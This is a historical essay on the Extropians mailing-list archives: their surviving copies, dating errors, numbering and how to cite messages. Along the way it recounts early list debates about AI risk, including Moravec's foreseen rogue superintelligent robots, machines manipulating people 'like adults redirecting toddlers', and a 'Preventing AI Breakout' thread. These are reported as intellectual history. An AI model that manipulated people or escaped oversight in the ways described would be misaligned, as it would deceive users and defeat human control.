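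Much of the AI discussion in the surviving digests, however, has nothing to do with danger. In early August, subscribers were still discussing John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer running a program does not understand anything. The *Extropians Digest* of 9 August contains a discussion of whether a strange contributor to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, was a program. Witham had looked into it and concluded that the contributor was a person with poor English and bad manners.

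The digests also give some idea of how the list might have received a call to regulate AI. In the same digest of 9 August, Nick Szabo used the phrase "Leading-edge Luddism" for proposals to halt or tightly regulate nanotechnology because of grey goo. A few weeks earlier Elias Israel had wondered how anyone could trust software to control tiny machines inside the body. Szabo asked him "What destructive power?" and argued that a single machine could do little harm.

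The digests also can't show who originated any of these ideas. The surviving text begins partway through the argument between Moravec and Witham. Dave Krieger, who doubted that intelligent machines would arrive soon, recalled a big debate with Tim Freeman on a cryonics mailing list more than a year earlier. In March, Vinge (1993) had told a NASA-sponsored symposium, in *Technological Singularity*, that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence was imminent.

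The basic worry was decades old by then. In a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a passage from before 1966 about how handing science and technology over to machines could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. According to the passage, the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Moravec, Witham and Swank were arguing about how anyone could do that.

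### Quoting messages written in confidence

There is a good case for not quoting the people in these digests, who wrote under the privacy rule and had practical reasons to want privacy. One subscriber, for example, wrote at length about how loosely an employer supervised the work, which is the kind of remark the rule was meant to protect. Many of the writers are probably still alive, and nobody is known to have released them from the arrangement or asked whether they minded. Moravec, when he promised to post the opening of his next chapter, added that there would be "no more leaks" after that. Even short quotations are not clearly exempt, since Hanson's 1996 plan required permission for quoted lines.

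The argument for quoting the early posts starts from their value. Yudkowsky called them part of humanity's heritage when he thought they had been destroyed. Hal Finney, whose posts appear in several of the digests, made a similar point more calmly in remarks that CryptoCoinsNews reprinted. He thought people might one day see the list's discussions as the birth of ideas important to humanity, and he wanted to preserve what remained. But Finney could speak only for himself, and wanting to preserve a text is different from agreeing to its publication.

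Historians also need to quote the exact words so that readers can check their claims. Paraphrasing Hanson's "insolent AI" as "rebellious AI" or "hostile AI" would make him sound more alarmed than he was. Leaving out names would also deny McCluskey the credit he deserves for his warning.

The weakest argument for quoting the files is that they are already on the web, so a quotation does no further harm. Whoever put them there may have broken the promise, in which case every use of the files spreads the breach. The scholarly argument is better, but it covers only what people wrote about public questions. It seems fair to paraphrase those posts, name their authors, and quote a few words where the wording matters. Remarks about family, health or employers should stay out. Anyone who wants to print whole messages should ask the writers first.

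## The public web archive from July 1996 and its copies

Consent is much less of a problem for messages sent from late July 1996 on, when the list moved to a server that David McFadzean ran and its messages began to appear on the public web. The archive was first on lucifer.com, the domain McFadzean used for his own email, but most people now read it in one of several copies, which differ in the years they cover and how they present the messages.

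### How Hypermail built the archive

McFadzean announced the archive's address on 25 July 1996, and when Freeman tried it a week later, it worked. On 3 August More called the archive a couple of weeks old, but it was probably only nine days old. The August 2000 index, *Extropians By Subject*, has a starting date of 10:39 on the morning of 25 July 1996 and an ending date of 7 February 2036, both outside the month it covers. The program probably printed the earliest and latest dates in the whole archive, and the latest came from a subscriber whose computer clock was wrong. If so, the first message in the archive dates from the morning of the day McFadzean announced it.

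According to Hypermail's documentation, Tom Gruber wrote the first version at a company called Enterprise Integration Technologies, and Kevin Hughes later rewrote it there in the programming language C. The rewrite was only two years old in 1996. Hughes (1994) explained in *ANNOUNCE: Hypermail in C, version 1.0* that the program worked from a mailbox file, one long text file with the messages stored end to end. It could also add a new message to an archive without rebuilding the rest.

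That last feature let the archive keep up with the list. At 8:22 a.m. on 24 February 2003, spike66 (2003) sent subscribers *time magazine article*, a report of a conference on the future of life. The web page's footer shows that Hypermail generated the page two and a half minutes later, with a link to the next message already in it.

### Quarterly and monthly folders

The archive exists in two arrangements. The older one, in a directory called "exi-lists", has a folder for each quarter, while the later one has a folder for each month. They hold largely the same messages, but different programs built them at different times.

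A program called CritMail made at least some of the quarterly pages. *extropians by date* (1999), an index from the last quarter of that year, lists the subjects and senders of messages 1200 to 1299. Nine of these hundred messages belong to a thread called "Preventing AI Breakout". Foresight Institute's *Foresight Archives* credits CritMail to Peter McCluskey and describes it as a way of making Hypermail into "fine-grained hypertext", which presumably meant that readers could link to a passage inside a message. McCluskey also took over maintaining Hypermail. He appears to be the McCluskey who warned the list in 1993 about machines that might be indifferent to people.

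Max More's message of June 1999, in which he told Yudkowsky to relax about the lost posts, survives in both the quarterly and monthly copies. The quarterly copy shows the time from his own computer, 20:48 with a Pacific offset, but it runs each paragraph together as one long line and joins two lines of his signature. The monthly copy keeps his line breaks. Monthly pages generally print the date in Mountain Time, so a message sent late in the evening from California can have a different date in each copy.

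The numbering also differs. It restarts in each quarterly folder, while on the monthly pages it runs through the whole archive, at least until the end of 2002. More's message is number 39,385 in the monthly pages' count. A message number is therefore not enough to identify a message unless the citation also names the folder.

The footers on the monthly pages are more misleading. Many are dated 1 or 2 November 2002, when somebody, presumably McFadzean, was rebuilding the old pages. These dates are easily mistaken for the end of the archive. The footer times on 1 November are 14:35 for Freeman's message of August 1996, 14:45 for one from November 1997, 15:04 for More's from June 1999, and 15:32 for one from December 2000. Hypermail was evidently working through the archive in order, at more than a thousand messages a minute. A message from April 2002 has a footer from the following morning,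 so the job must have stopped overnight or needed a second run.

The quarterly index from 1999 has the opposite problem, because CritMail last built it on 16 December, two weeks before the quarter ended. The page lists messages from well before that date, so the program probably rebuilt every index page each time it ran, which would make 16 December its last run for the folder. The quarterly copy may therefore lack the last two weeks of 1999, and the monthly copy is the better place to look first for messages from those weeks.

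### The forum copy of 2002

Another copy was briefly available on the Institute's own website. McFadzean (2002), in *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, told subscribers that a new web forum contained "a complete archive" of list messages from July 1996 onward. The software had automatically created an account for everyone who had ever posted to the list. Messages sent to either the forum or the list appeared on both.

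Some of what looks like email in the archive after April 2002, including McFadzean's own announcement, therefore began on a web page. The archived copy of his announcement still has the forum's codes for italics and a stray backslash before every apostrophe.

"Complete" was probably too strong, since another subscriber observed the same year that each of the list's archives occasionally missed a few messages. But a forum fed directly by the list might have caught some that Hypermail dropped. No working copy of the forum has been found. Deku-shrub, who pieced together most of the Institute's magazine, described the website that hosted the forum as "very slow and broken" after the Institute closed.

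### Muehlhauser's upload and Dai's mirror

In 2012, while compiling his timeline of ideas about AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser downloaded the messages from 1998 to 2003 from lucifer.com and put them online again. He left out earlier messages because he believed they were all private, but the public archive began about a year and a half before 1998. Wei Dai found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the same archive and asked why anybody thought they were private.

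Dai also noticed that none of the messages appeared in Google. They were missing because lucifer.com had excluded the archive from search engines through its robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated programs should leave alone. Anyone with the address could still read the messages, but a historian who searched Google for a phrase would have found nothing from lucifer.com and might have concluded that the Extropians never used the phrase.

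The reason for the exclusion is unclear. It may have been meant to reduce the load on the server, or to keep old posts from appearing when somebody searched for a subscriber's name. The second reason is plausible because subscribers had worried in 2000 about outsiders using their posts against them, but there is no record of McFadzean giving either reason.

Dai responded by making a mirror at extropians.weidai.com and submitting it to Google. He kept the files in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing service that also hosted the website for free. His mirror begins in 1996 and reaches at least April 2003, which makes it the best single copy for most purposes. It still worked in 2026, though Boyd Kane found it hard to navigate.

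Even a former administrator seems to prefer Dai's mirror. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarises an essay by somebody who ran the list in 1996, presumably McFadzean, that refers readers to the mirror. The summary is a weak source for the history of the list because it offers little beyond the writer's own claims, but it is reasonable evidence that a person who knew the original archive now sends people to the mirror.

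### The diyhpl.us copies and Kane's explorer

The diyhpl.us server, which also holds the 1993 digests, has both arrangements of the public archive. Its monthly copy begins with the first messages of July 1996. The latest message found there by searching is *RE: Extropian separation*, from December 2002, whose footer is dated 15 January 2003. The footer of the August 2000 index is dated less than four minutes later. The files must have been copied after that evening, and the copy seems to lack the list's last few months.

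Kane built his explorer with the AI model Claude, turning a download of the raw messages into a new website where readers can follow a thread, list one author's posts, or look at a map that places messages on similar subjects near each other. He added links to the Internet Archive for the many web addresses that no longer work. He also tidied the way quoted lines appear, which makes the messages easier to read but less suitable as a source for exact wording. A message found in the explorer is better quoted from Dai's mirror or diyhpl.us.

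| Copy | Coverage | Format | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| lucifer.com | July 1996 to at least April 2003 | CritMail and Hypermail pages | The original; still online in 2012 |
| ExI BBS | July 1996 to at least April 2002 | Web forum | No working copy known |
| Muehlhauser's upload | 1998 to 2003 | Files from lucifer.com | Dai's mirror replaces it |
| Dai's mirror | July 1996 to at least 11 April 2003 | Web pages, with a GitHub repository | Working |
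| diyhpl.us, quarterly | Includes June to December 1999; full range uncertain | CritMail pages | Working |
| diyhpl.us, monthly | July 1996 to December 2002 | Hypermail pages | Working |
| Kane's explorer | Both lists, to 2026 | Searchable website | Working in 2026; no promise of updates |
| lists.extropy.org | October 2003 onwards | Pipermail pages | Working; the list is still active |

### The end of the old list

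The latest message that searching finds in Dai's mirror is the conference programme that Hughes posted on 11 April 2003, but its page links to a later one, from Karen Rand Smigrodzki about Iraq. The list member who remembered the six-month gap before extropy-chat as a year and a half perhaps misremembered 2003 as 2002.

The last pages give some support to his account of technical trouble. In February Hypermail was publishing messages within minutes, but it did not generate Hughes's page until the next day. Part of the email's header, normally hidden, appears in the text of that page. The message numbering had also restarted by then. Each of these could have an unrelated cause, but together they suggest that somebody was repairing or replacing the system in the spring of 2003.

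What happened over the summer is less clear. The list may have continued for months with a broken archive, or it may have stopped almost at once. If it continued for six months at its recent rate, about 11,000 messages would have been lost.

### Counting the messages

Kane counted about 130,000 messages, an average of 65 per author. The running numbers in the monthly copy provide a rough check on his total.

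| Date of message | Running number | Average per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 17,846 | About 1,100 (since July 1996) |
| June 1999 | 39,385 | About 1,100 |
| December 2000 | 74,021 | About 1,900 |
| December 2002 | 117,356 | About 1,800 |

The December 2000 row comes from *Re: CULTURE: Chicago Tribune on Futurists*, a reply to a newspaper article about the movement. If the list had continued at 1,800 messages a month, the total would have reached about 124,000 by the middle of April 2003. Kane's figure is about 6,000 higher. He may have rounded up, the list may have been busier because subscribers were arguing about the war in Iraq, or his data may include duplicates or messages from after April. Sorting his data by date would show which, and might also establish the end date.

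The running numbers are less helpful for finding gaps. Hypermail numbered the messages it received, so a week when nothing reached the archive would leave no break in the count. A missing month would lower the average over a year and a half by only about five per cent, too little to notice. No missing month is known so far, and messages survive from every year between 1996 and 2003. A proper check would compare the totals in all the monthly indexes and look for suspiciously low ones.

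Some discussions were probably never in the archive. In November 1997 More announced that several restricted lists for special purposes would open soon, and the public copies do not appear to include them. He also announced that only members of the Institute would be able to post to the main list, though others could still read it. His plan for the Select list, announced the following May, left the main list open to everyone, so the restriction either never took effect or did not last long.

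Dai's mirror has nearly everything that the public archive from July 1996 is known to have held. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* described the Extropians' messages as surviving in "various dumps of archive sections", with no complete archive anywhere. This is true of the list's whole history, but it understates how much from the years after July 1996 survives in one place.

### extropy-chat after the Institute closed

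The extropy-chat archive uses a program called Pipermail. Its pages differ from Hypermail's in having "[extropy-chat]" before each subject, times in UTC, and "at" instead of "@" in email addresses. Pipermail also stores attachments separately from messages, so a reader may have to open a second file to see everything the author sent.

When Vita-More announced the Institute's closure in May 2006, she said its website would become a library of transhumanism and named both email lists among the Institute's achievements. She did not say who would run extropy-chat afterwards or pay for its server. The list stayed at its lists.extropy.org address, and members were still posting there in 2026.

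By Kane's totals, extropy-chat contributed about 126,000 messages in more than twenty-two years, or fewer than 500 a month. That is less than a third of the old list's average.

### How easily the record could disappear

The old public archive is fairly safe. Dai's repository is on a large commercial service, and anyone can download a full copy. If Dai let his domain name lapse, the web addresses that historians have cited would break, but the files would remain. At about three kilobytes each, the typical size in 1993, all 130,000 messages would take up about 400 megabytes, less than a CD holds, before adding the code for the web pages.

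Every known copy descends from McFadzean's server, lucifer.com. If a message never reached the server, or the software there damaged it, the later copies will have the same gap or error. Identical text in Dai's mirror and on diyhpl.us therefore does not confirm that the text is right.

Other parts of the record have far less protection. The 1993 digests are known only from diyhpl.us. The first months of 2003 are in Dai's mirror but apparently not in the monthly copy on diyhpl.us. Extropy-chat has one official archive, on a domain that belonged to a now defunct organisation, and Kane's edition, which he runs on a small server and has not promised to keep updating.

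Volunteers have not filled the gap. Archive Team, a group that saves websites before they vanish, has a page of sites about the future, *ArchiveBot/Futurology*, which lists 150 as saved and 85 as not yet saved. The wiki on diyhpl.us is among the unsaved, and lucifer.com, lists.extropy.org and Dai's mirror are not listed. Other groups may have copied them. But extropy-chat is as large as the old list and at much greater risk of being lost, and a public repository like Dai's would protect it at almost no cost.

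## Finding, dating and attributing a message

Most of the public messages now exist in several copies, but a researcher still has to find the right message, date it and work out who wrote each line. Each step is easy to get wrong, because subscribers wrote for people who already knew them and some of their computers had the wrong date.

### Searching for an idea

No search engine covers the whole record reliably. Google can search Dai's mirror, but Google does not promise to index every page of a site. The 1993 digests are long text files, so a search result there may be buried among other messages in a file of 50,000 characters or more. The safest method is to download the raw messages and search them directly, though even this finds only messages containing the words the researcher thinks to search for.

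Subscribers often used different words from today's. Hanson wrote of "insolent AI", and McCluskey called neural networks "connectionism". The best guide to the list's vocabulary is a glossary that More (2001) posted in December 2001, almost ten years after its first version. It defines "infomorph" as a mind that lives in a computer, and "disasterbation", which Dave Krieger coined in 1993, as idly imagining catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. Searching for "disasterbation" may turn up hostile replies to people who worried about AI.

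More admitted that the glossary lacked even obvious terms such as "singularitarian". Anders Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* has another glossary, which includes "Power", Vernor Vinge's word for a posthuman being of tremendous intelligence, but a search for "power" will mostly find messages about electricity and politics.

Searches can also miss misspelled names. In the passages that Moravec quoted in July 1993, Hanson called him "Morevac" three times, so a search of Hanson's words for the correct spelling would miss all three.

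Kane's explorer also lets readers look for messages by meaning. A language model turned each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so one about insolent AI should be close to one about disobedient robots, even if they share few words.

An embedding usually has hundreds of numbers, too many dimensions to draw, so Kane used a program called UMAP to place the messages on a flat map. UMAP uses the full embeddings to link each message to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the map to keep linked messages close together and push unlinked ones apart. Flattening distorts some distances, so while messages close together on the map are usually alike, a wide gap between two groups may not reflect a large difference between them.

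Each message also gets only one place on the map, however many subjects it covers, so a long post about taxes with one sentence about dangerous AI would probably appear among the tax posts. Readers cannot type in an idea and find the messages closest to it, because the explorer runs on a small server. Kane instead grouped the embeddings into labelled clusters, and readers can search the labels. A few unusual messages could easily be in a cluster whose label describes something else.

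The explorer's tags are simpler because they depend on keywords. A danger tag based on words like "risk" and "threat" would miss McCluskey's remark about people's indifference to ants.

These tools can find messages, but an empty result does not prove that an idea was absent. Anyone who wants to argue that nobody discussed an idea in a particular month has to read that month's messages. For August 2000, this would take about 27 hours at a minute per message.

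### Subject lines that no longer fit

Reading only the subject lines is quicker than reading the messages but less reliable, because discussions drifted. Careful subscribers noted the change, as in "Death Symbols was: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again" (August 2000 index, *Extropians*). Others kept the old subject or damaged it. The same index lists "No nanotech before AI)", apparently the end of a longer subject line. Small changes to a subject line also split discussions. In June 1999, Yudkowsky, More and others argued about the state of the list under "Nextropians", "Nextropians." with a full stop, and "Nextropians: Where R They Now?"

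The digests' contents lists are also unreliable. Edgar Swank's post "AI's as dangerous slaves" is one of the most relevant in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August 1993, but its title is missing from the contents. The list opens with a blank title and the note "3 msgs", which probably refers to Swank's post and two about John Searle whose titles are also missing. A researcher who skimmed the contents for AI would find only Searle's Chinese Room.

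### Wrong dates and a private calendar

The date on a message normally comes from the sender's computer, so it can be wrong. The August 2000 index, for example, ends on 7 February 2036. Some computer systems count time in seconds from the start of 1900, and if they store the count in 32 bits, it returns to zero on that day. The false date is less than three hours after the count returns to zero. Somebody's clock had probably reset to zero, and a program then read the zero as 2036.

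A date that is too early does more harm to a history of ideas, because it can make someone seem to have had an idea first. The clock on Mark McFadden's computer seems to have been a month behind in the summer of 1993. In the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, his reply to Krieger is dated 26 June, although it quotes a post that Krieger sent on 26 July. In Extropy Institute's digest of 16 July, another reply dated 15 June answers a post of 15 July. If only the month is wrong, he answered one post in 44 minutes and the other in 87, which is believable. The weekday can't be used to detect the error, because the computer worked it out from the wrong date. McFadden's header has "Sat, 26 Jun", and 26 June 1993 was a Saturday.

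The surrounding evidence corrects the error. McFadden must have written his reply after the post it quotes. The digest's headers give the latest possible time, since each server that passes on an email adds a line with its name and the time. The digest left the list's server at 15:29 Eastern time on 27 July, about 23 hours after Krieger's post. The other messages in the digest are all from the afternoon and evening of 26 July, so McFadden's probably is too.

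The digests usually leave out the headers of individual posts, but one full set survives from July 1993 because Steve Witham forwarded a stray message back to the list. Dean Tribble had sent help commands to the whole list, presumably by mistake. His computer recorded sending them at 17:51:17 Pacific time on 15 July, but the list's server recorded passing them on sixteen seconds earlier, a discrepancy small enough that it would rarely matter. The message then took more than thirteen hours to reach Witham's machine. With delays like this, two people could make the same point on the same day without either having read the other's post, so the later post may not be a reply to the earlier one or borrow from it.

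A reply can also settle a message's date when two copies disagree because of their time zones. The quarterly pages date More's message *META: New horizons for the Extropians list* to 23:14 Pacific Time on 16 June 1999, while the monthly copy gives 00:14 Mountain Time on 17 June. Harvey Newstrom (1999), in *Re: META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, quoted it with the time 2:14 am on 17 June, which is the same moment in Eastern Time and independently confirms the date. Converting every time to UTC removes the discrepancy and dates More's message to 06:14 on 17 June.

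The list's software also used its own calendar. The digest of 27 July 1993 has an extra header dated "July 27, 373 P.N.O." Subtracting 373 from 1993 gives 1620, the year Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*, which *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes as a common starting point for the Enlightenment. P.N.O. therefore probably stands for "post Novum Organum", though no explanation from the time has turned up. At least one subscriber, Craig Presson, used the calendar in his email signature.

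These dates follow UTC, so the digest sent on the evening of 16 July has the date "July 17, 373 P.N.O." The calendar does not seem to have lasted. In December 2000 Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever compiled a transhumanist calendar. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Happy Holidays*, mentioned Auguste Comte's positivist calendar and his own list of holidays, but not P.N.O.

Even a correct date shows only when somebody posted a text. Bijok (1997), in *Before Now*, mocked an Extropian proposal to count years from Galileo or a similar figure instead of from the birth of Jesus. He posted the essay in January 1997, but its copyright line is dated 1994. The text supports the earlier date because it places the end of the Second World War 49 years in the past. The essay is therefore evidence of an argument from the private years, although it is in the public archive.

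### Why the counts mislead

Moravec's reply to Hanson appears three times in the digest of 27 July 1993. Two copies have the same time, 18:25:41, so he probably sent that message once and a fault delivered it twice. The third is from 18:45:08, and perhaps he sent it because he had not seen the first arrive. Harry Shapiro posted a test message 22 minutes later, which also suggests that the list was having trouble.

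The digest of sixteen messages has only fourteen different ones, and the two extra copies take up about a fifth of its text. A program that removed messages with identical times would still leave two copies of Moravec's post, because their times differ, so comparing the wording is better.

The opposite problem is a single message that contains many others. Edward Case's *RE: extropians-digest V5 #219* (10 August 2000) has one paragraph about the speed of light, followed by the whole digest he was answering. The digest contains at least seventeen posts, on subjects from weather control to fish in space. The archive counts all this as one message by Case, so a search for a sentence by Hal Finney or the writer Damien Broderick may return it under Case's name. It is also hard to predict where the message would appear on a map made from embeddings. The message is still useful because it preserves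 a second copy of those posts as the digest's subscribers received them.

The digests' numbers are not reliable evidence of their order or of how many are missing. The digest of 16 July 1993 is number 394, while that of 27 July is number 207. Between those dates the digest moved to another server, and the numbering apparently changed with it. Sorting by number would therefore reverse these two digests, and subtracting one number from the other would wrongly suggest that 187 digests are lost.

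The new numbers seem to follow the calendar. If 1 January is day zero, as it is in many programs, then the two digests are numbered by the day of the year, 207 for 27 July and 212 for 1 August. Under this system the number would go up by one each day, however much people wrote, and several digests sent on the same day would share a number. The old numbering may have followed the calendar too. The heading of digest 394 is dated 17 July, which is day 197, and 394 is twice 197. This would fit two digests a day, but with only one example it could be a coincidence.

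### Who wrote which line

A line usually gained an angle bracket each time somebody quoted it, so a line with two brackets usually comes from someone the quoted person was quoting. Sandberg's message about calendars begins with a note that Yudkowsky "writes:", but the next line, about Isaac Newton's birthday, has two brackets and comes from an earlier writer. Yudkowsky wrote the question on the line after that, though a careless reader would credit him with both lines.

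Email programs sometimes added an angle bracket to a line that was not a quotation. They often stored messages in one long file and used the word "From" at the start of a line to recognise where a new message began, so they put a bracket before any line of a message's text that began with "From". In the digest that Case copied, one of Finney's own sentences about the origin of the universe has a bracket for this reason and now looks like a quotation.

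People on the list also misattributed each other's words. In July 1993 Tim Starr was defending Searle against most of the list, in long posts that answered several people at once. Presson complained that Starr had joined his comments to Perry Metzger's, "putting my words in Perry's mouth". Starr replied in the digest of 1 August, "Yes, I regret the mistake." Anyone relying on Starr's earlier post would credit Metzger with Presson's words.

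Krieger complained instead that Starr had quoted his claim that mental agents probably do not program themselves but had left out his reason for it. Starr admitted that he had cut the reason deliberately, because he could not yet say what was wrong with it, but denied any dishonesty. The quotation was accurate and correctly attributed, but it still misrepresented Krieger.

Swank's post in the same digest is also easy to misattribute. He introduced a long passage with "Peter C. McCluskey said:" but put no brackets before it, and his own comments follow in the same style. A search for the doubt about verifying a neural network's conditioning could therefore lead to Swank's message, although the doubt was McCluskey's. Wherever possible, quotations should come from the original message rather than a reply.

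Programs that convert web pages to plain text often drop email addresses, and if the sender's account gave no name, the whole author line disappears. Tom Bell's June 1999 message about the list's supposed golden age lost its author line this way. When Russell Whitaker (1996) answered one of Bell's posts in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, he identified the author only as T0Morrow, with a zero for the first "o", so a search for "Tomorrow" would miss it.

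The unsigned message of June 2000 about the old privacy rule may lack an author's name for the same reason. Finney is a candidate because his posts that Case copied that summer came from an account that gave no name. But he signed those posts "Hal", and other subscribers had nameless accounts too. Hypermail usually keeps the sender's name and address in the source code of each web page, so checking it might show who wrote the message.

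Many subscribers also used several names. Shapiro's test message has "Harry Shapiro" at the top and "Harry S. Hawk" at the bottom. Brian Hawthorne signed himself Rowan. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that Max More was originally named Max O'Connor, so anything he wrote under that name needs a separate search. First names are not enough to identify an author, because the digest that Case copied has posts by two Damiens. Kane's figure of 2,000 authors may include some people more than once.

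### Jokes, dead links and private replies

A keyword search for messages about killer machines might well return a joke. On 8 August 2000, under the subject line "Re: worth a laugh", Patrick Wilken spelled out people's names as if they were robot acronyms. He told the list that his own first name stood for "Positronic Artificial Technician Responsible for Infiltration and Ceaseless Killing".

Provocation is harder to recognise. Later that month a subscriber called den Otter wrote that the Singularity was coming and "NO FLESH SHALL BE SPARED!", which by itself looks like an early prediction that AI would kill everyone. When somebody disputed it, den Otter (2000) explained in *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* that the slogan could mean either extinction or people leaving their bodies behind by uploading, and said "that's the beauty of it". It would be wrong to count him among those who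 predicted extinction without mentioning his reply.

Some messages depend on material that was never posted to the list. More's *New horizons* message refers readers to a web page for his first proposal about reorganising the list, so without the page his argument is incomplete. Kane's links to the Internet Archive can help, but a page's owner may have changed it between the date of the message and the date the page was saved. References to published papers last better. One of the posts that Case copied cites more than a dozen physics papers by their catalogue numbers, which readers can still look up.

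Private email is usually unavailable. After apologising to Krieger in public, Starr said he would also write to him privately, so the end of their quarrel is probably lost. But silence on the list does not prove that a conversation was going on elsewhere. In June 1999 somebody using the name Heywood Floyd, a character from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, suggested that More was absent because he was busy with private correspondence. More answered that he was working about 80 hours a week and was behind with his email in general.

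### Citing the exchange about the lost archives

More's reassurance to Yudkowsky in June 1999 is a good example to cite because it is short and survives in two copies with different numbers. It also shows why a citation should include the message being answered. More's reply begins with a quotation from "you", and only the greeting "Eliezer, relax!" shows whom he meant. More left out Newstrom's remarks, which had provoked Yudkowsky's outburst about the lost posts. He also left out the joke that ended it, "I'm afraid I'm going to have to shoot you now," so Yudkowsky sounds more solemn in the quotation than he was.

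| Detail to give | For More's reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author, as the message gives it | Max More | People changed names and shared first names |
| Exact subject line | "Re: Nextropians" | "Re: Nextropians." is a separate thread |
| Date, time and time zone | 16 June 1999, 20:48:52 Pacific time (03:48:52 UTC on 17 June) | The day depends on the time zone |
| Message answered | Yudkowsky, "Re: Nextropians", 16 June 1999, 05:57:07 Central time | More quoted only part of it |
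| Copy, folder and number | diyhpl.us: monthly copy, June 1999, no. 39385; quarterly copy, second quarter of 1999, no. 4064 | Each copy has its own numbering |
| A few exact words | "Yes, the list *is* archived" | Readers can search for them if the web address stops working |

The citation should also give the web address and the date the researcher read the page. The monthly copy of this message is better to quote because it keeps More's line breaks.

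Each message also has a message ID, a code assigned by an email program or server, which stays the same when the message moves to another website. Hypermail usually stores it in the page's hidden code. On the 1993 list, the server replaced the sender's ID with its own but kept the original in a separate header, so a citation should say which one it uses. The server's IDs also contain the date and time. When Presson answered a post by Nick Szabo on 16 July 1993, he cut most of Szabo's text but kept an ID beginning 9307160233, which means 02:33 UTC on 16 July 1993. This would date Szabo's post even if no copy of it survived.

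If a date is clearly wrong, the citation should give both the printed date and the corrected one, with the reason for the correction. For McFadden's reply about television, the citation would read "26 June 1993, corrected to 26 July because it answers a post of that day". Changing the date without comment would make the message harder to find, since every copy of the digest still has the printed date.

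## Sources outside the archive that can check it

All copies of the public archive come from McFadzean's server, so an independent check requires text that reached readers by another route. The Institute's printed magazine is the largest such source. Some subscribers also kept their own texts, picked out favourite posts or wrote to other lists.

### The printed magazine

*Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, covering nearly all of the list's private years. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) reported having pieced together most of the run. Phil Goetz, who had reviewed books for issue 15, later scanned seven more issues and thought that only issue 2 was still missing. Prisco now maintains a set of all 17.

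Some of the scans are only images of pages, so their text can't be searched. The scan of *Extropy* issue 10 (1993) that Famicoman, an Internet Archive user, uploaded in 2020 includes machine-read text, but such text can contain errors. The Neural Archive's contents page for the same issue, Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), has "Objectivisnn" for "Objectivism", apparently because a program misread the "m". The page's heading is also misleading, because this was the second number of volume 4, not the magazine's second issue.

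The first article in issue 10 is about machine intelligence. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, predicted that robots would settle space and that competition would push them to turn whatever they owned into better and better computers. He estimated how much room this would create:

- A person with immediate surroundings might take up 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would need 10²⁴.
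- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, which could store 10⁵⁴ bits at 100 atoms per bit.
- One solar system could therefore hold 10³⁰ such cities.

Moravec still expected human beings to do badly there. He imagined uploaded people and AIs trading with each other for memory and computing time. The uploaded people would have to pay for a simulated body and for turning data into things a human mind can picture, such as books or coins, while the AIs would work on the data directly. To keep up, people would drop the simulated body and then replace parts of their minds with programs bought from the AIs, until what remained was no longer human. People disappear in this story because staying human is too expensive, without anyone attacking them.

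The magazine's date for *Pigs in Cyberspace* is misleading. Carnegie Mellon University's entry gives March 1993, but Elon University's collection of old predictions lists it as a speech to a library technology conference in 1992. Jason Asbahr posted the text to Usenet on 4 October 1992, under a heading dated May.

The chapter opening that Moravec posted to the list in July 1993 reuses phrases from the earlier essay, including "increasingly more cyber-stuff between any two points". He had therefore published much of his vision of a universe turned into computers before he posted it to the list. The essay does not mention the robots that defend Earth, or their defeat, so the list post may still be the earliest surviving version of that part.

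Arguments also went from the list into print. On 25 July 1993, Hanson wrote in the *Extropians Digest* that a person who owned many slaves, each nearly as productive as the owner, might not want to work at all. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) makes almost the same comparison for people who own loyal AIs of human ability. The article, in issue 13, is mainly about what would happen if such AI proved too hard to build and uploading came first. An uploaded contract lawyer willing to work for low pay could keep copying herself until wages in her profession fell to the least she would accept, and her copies might then make up much of the profession. Hanson thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. The article is dated 8 March 1994, and almost none of the list's messages from that year survive.

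Reboil's *Extropy* lists the articles in issues 2 to 17 of the magazine, and is a quick way to check claims about who wrote what. It lists nothing by Yudkowsky, although Deku-shrub described the magazine's AI articles as featuring "Eliezer". Simon Levy's series on neural networks began in issue 4, before the mailing list existed, so some of the people who argued about such networks in 1993 had probably read an introduction to them. Max More appears as Max T. O'Connor up to issue 5 and as Max More from issue 6, which came out in 1990, so his posts to the mailing list should all be under the newer name.

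None of the titles Reboil lists mentions a danger from AI, but the list is incomplete. *EXTROPY #17 details* (More, 1996), sent to subscribers on 2 August 1996, gives the contents of the final issue, including letters, columns and several book reviews that Reboil omits. The letters might well have included a reader's worry about AI. The issue was officially dated "2nd half 1996/376pno", which includes the year in the Institute's private calendar, but More expected it out later that August.

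### Moravec's own copies

An author's own copy is most useful when only part of a post survives. Moravec posted his chapter "The Age of Robots" to the list, but only the extracts that subscribers quoted have turned up. He also put an article with the same title, dated June 1993, on his website. Hanson's extracts match it almost word for word, including a slip, "foresight and flexibly", where Moravec evidently meant "flexibility".

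The article can therefore fill some of the gaps, including an important one. Hanson quoted the passage about building laws into robot companies, then skipped to the law-abiding companies that would suppress outlaws, marking the cut with an ellipsis. In the omitted text, Moravec explained where outlaws would come from. He expected the machines to interpret their laws creatively at times, so people would need a period of tuning to secure the intended spirit. Even then, accident, unintended interactions or human malice could produce "a rogue robot or corporation, with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals".

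Someone who read only the surviving digests would miss this warning and might think Moravec more complacent than he was. The article also describes how companies competing for customers would study human psychology until they could manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

The chapter differed from the article and was probably longer. Paul Cisek quoted a passage from the chapter about controlling the weather that does not seem to be in the article, and in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July Moravec referred Hanson to remarks on nanotechnology late in the chapter. It is just possible that the chapter never included the sentence about rogue robots, or that Moravec added it to his web copy later. The printed conference version would at least show whether he had written the sentence by April 1994.

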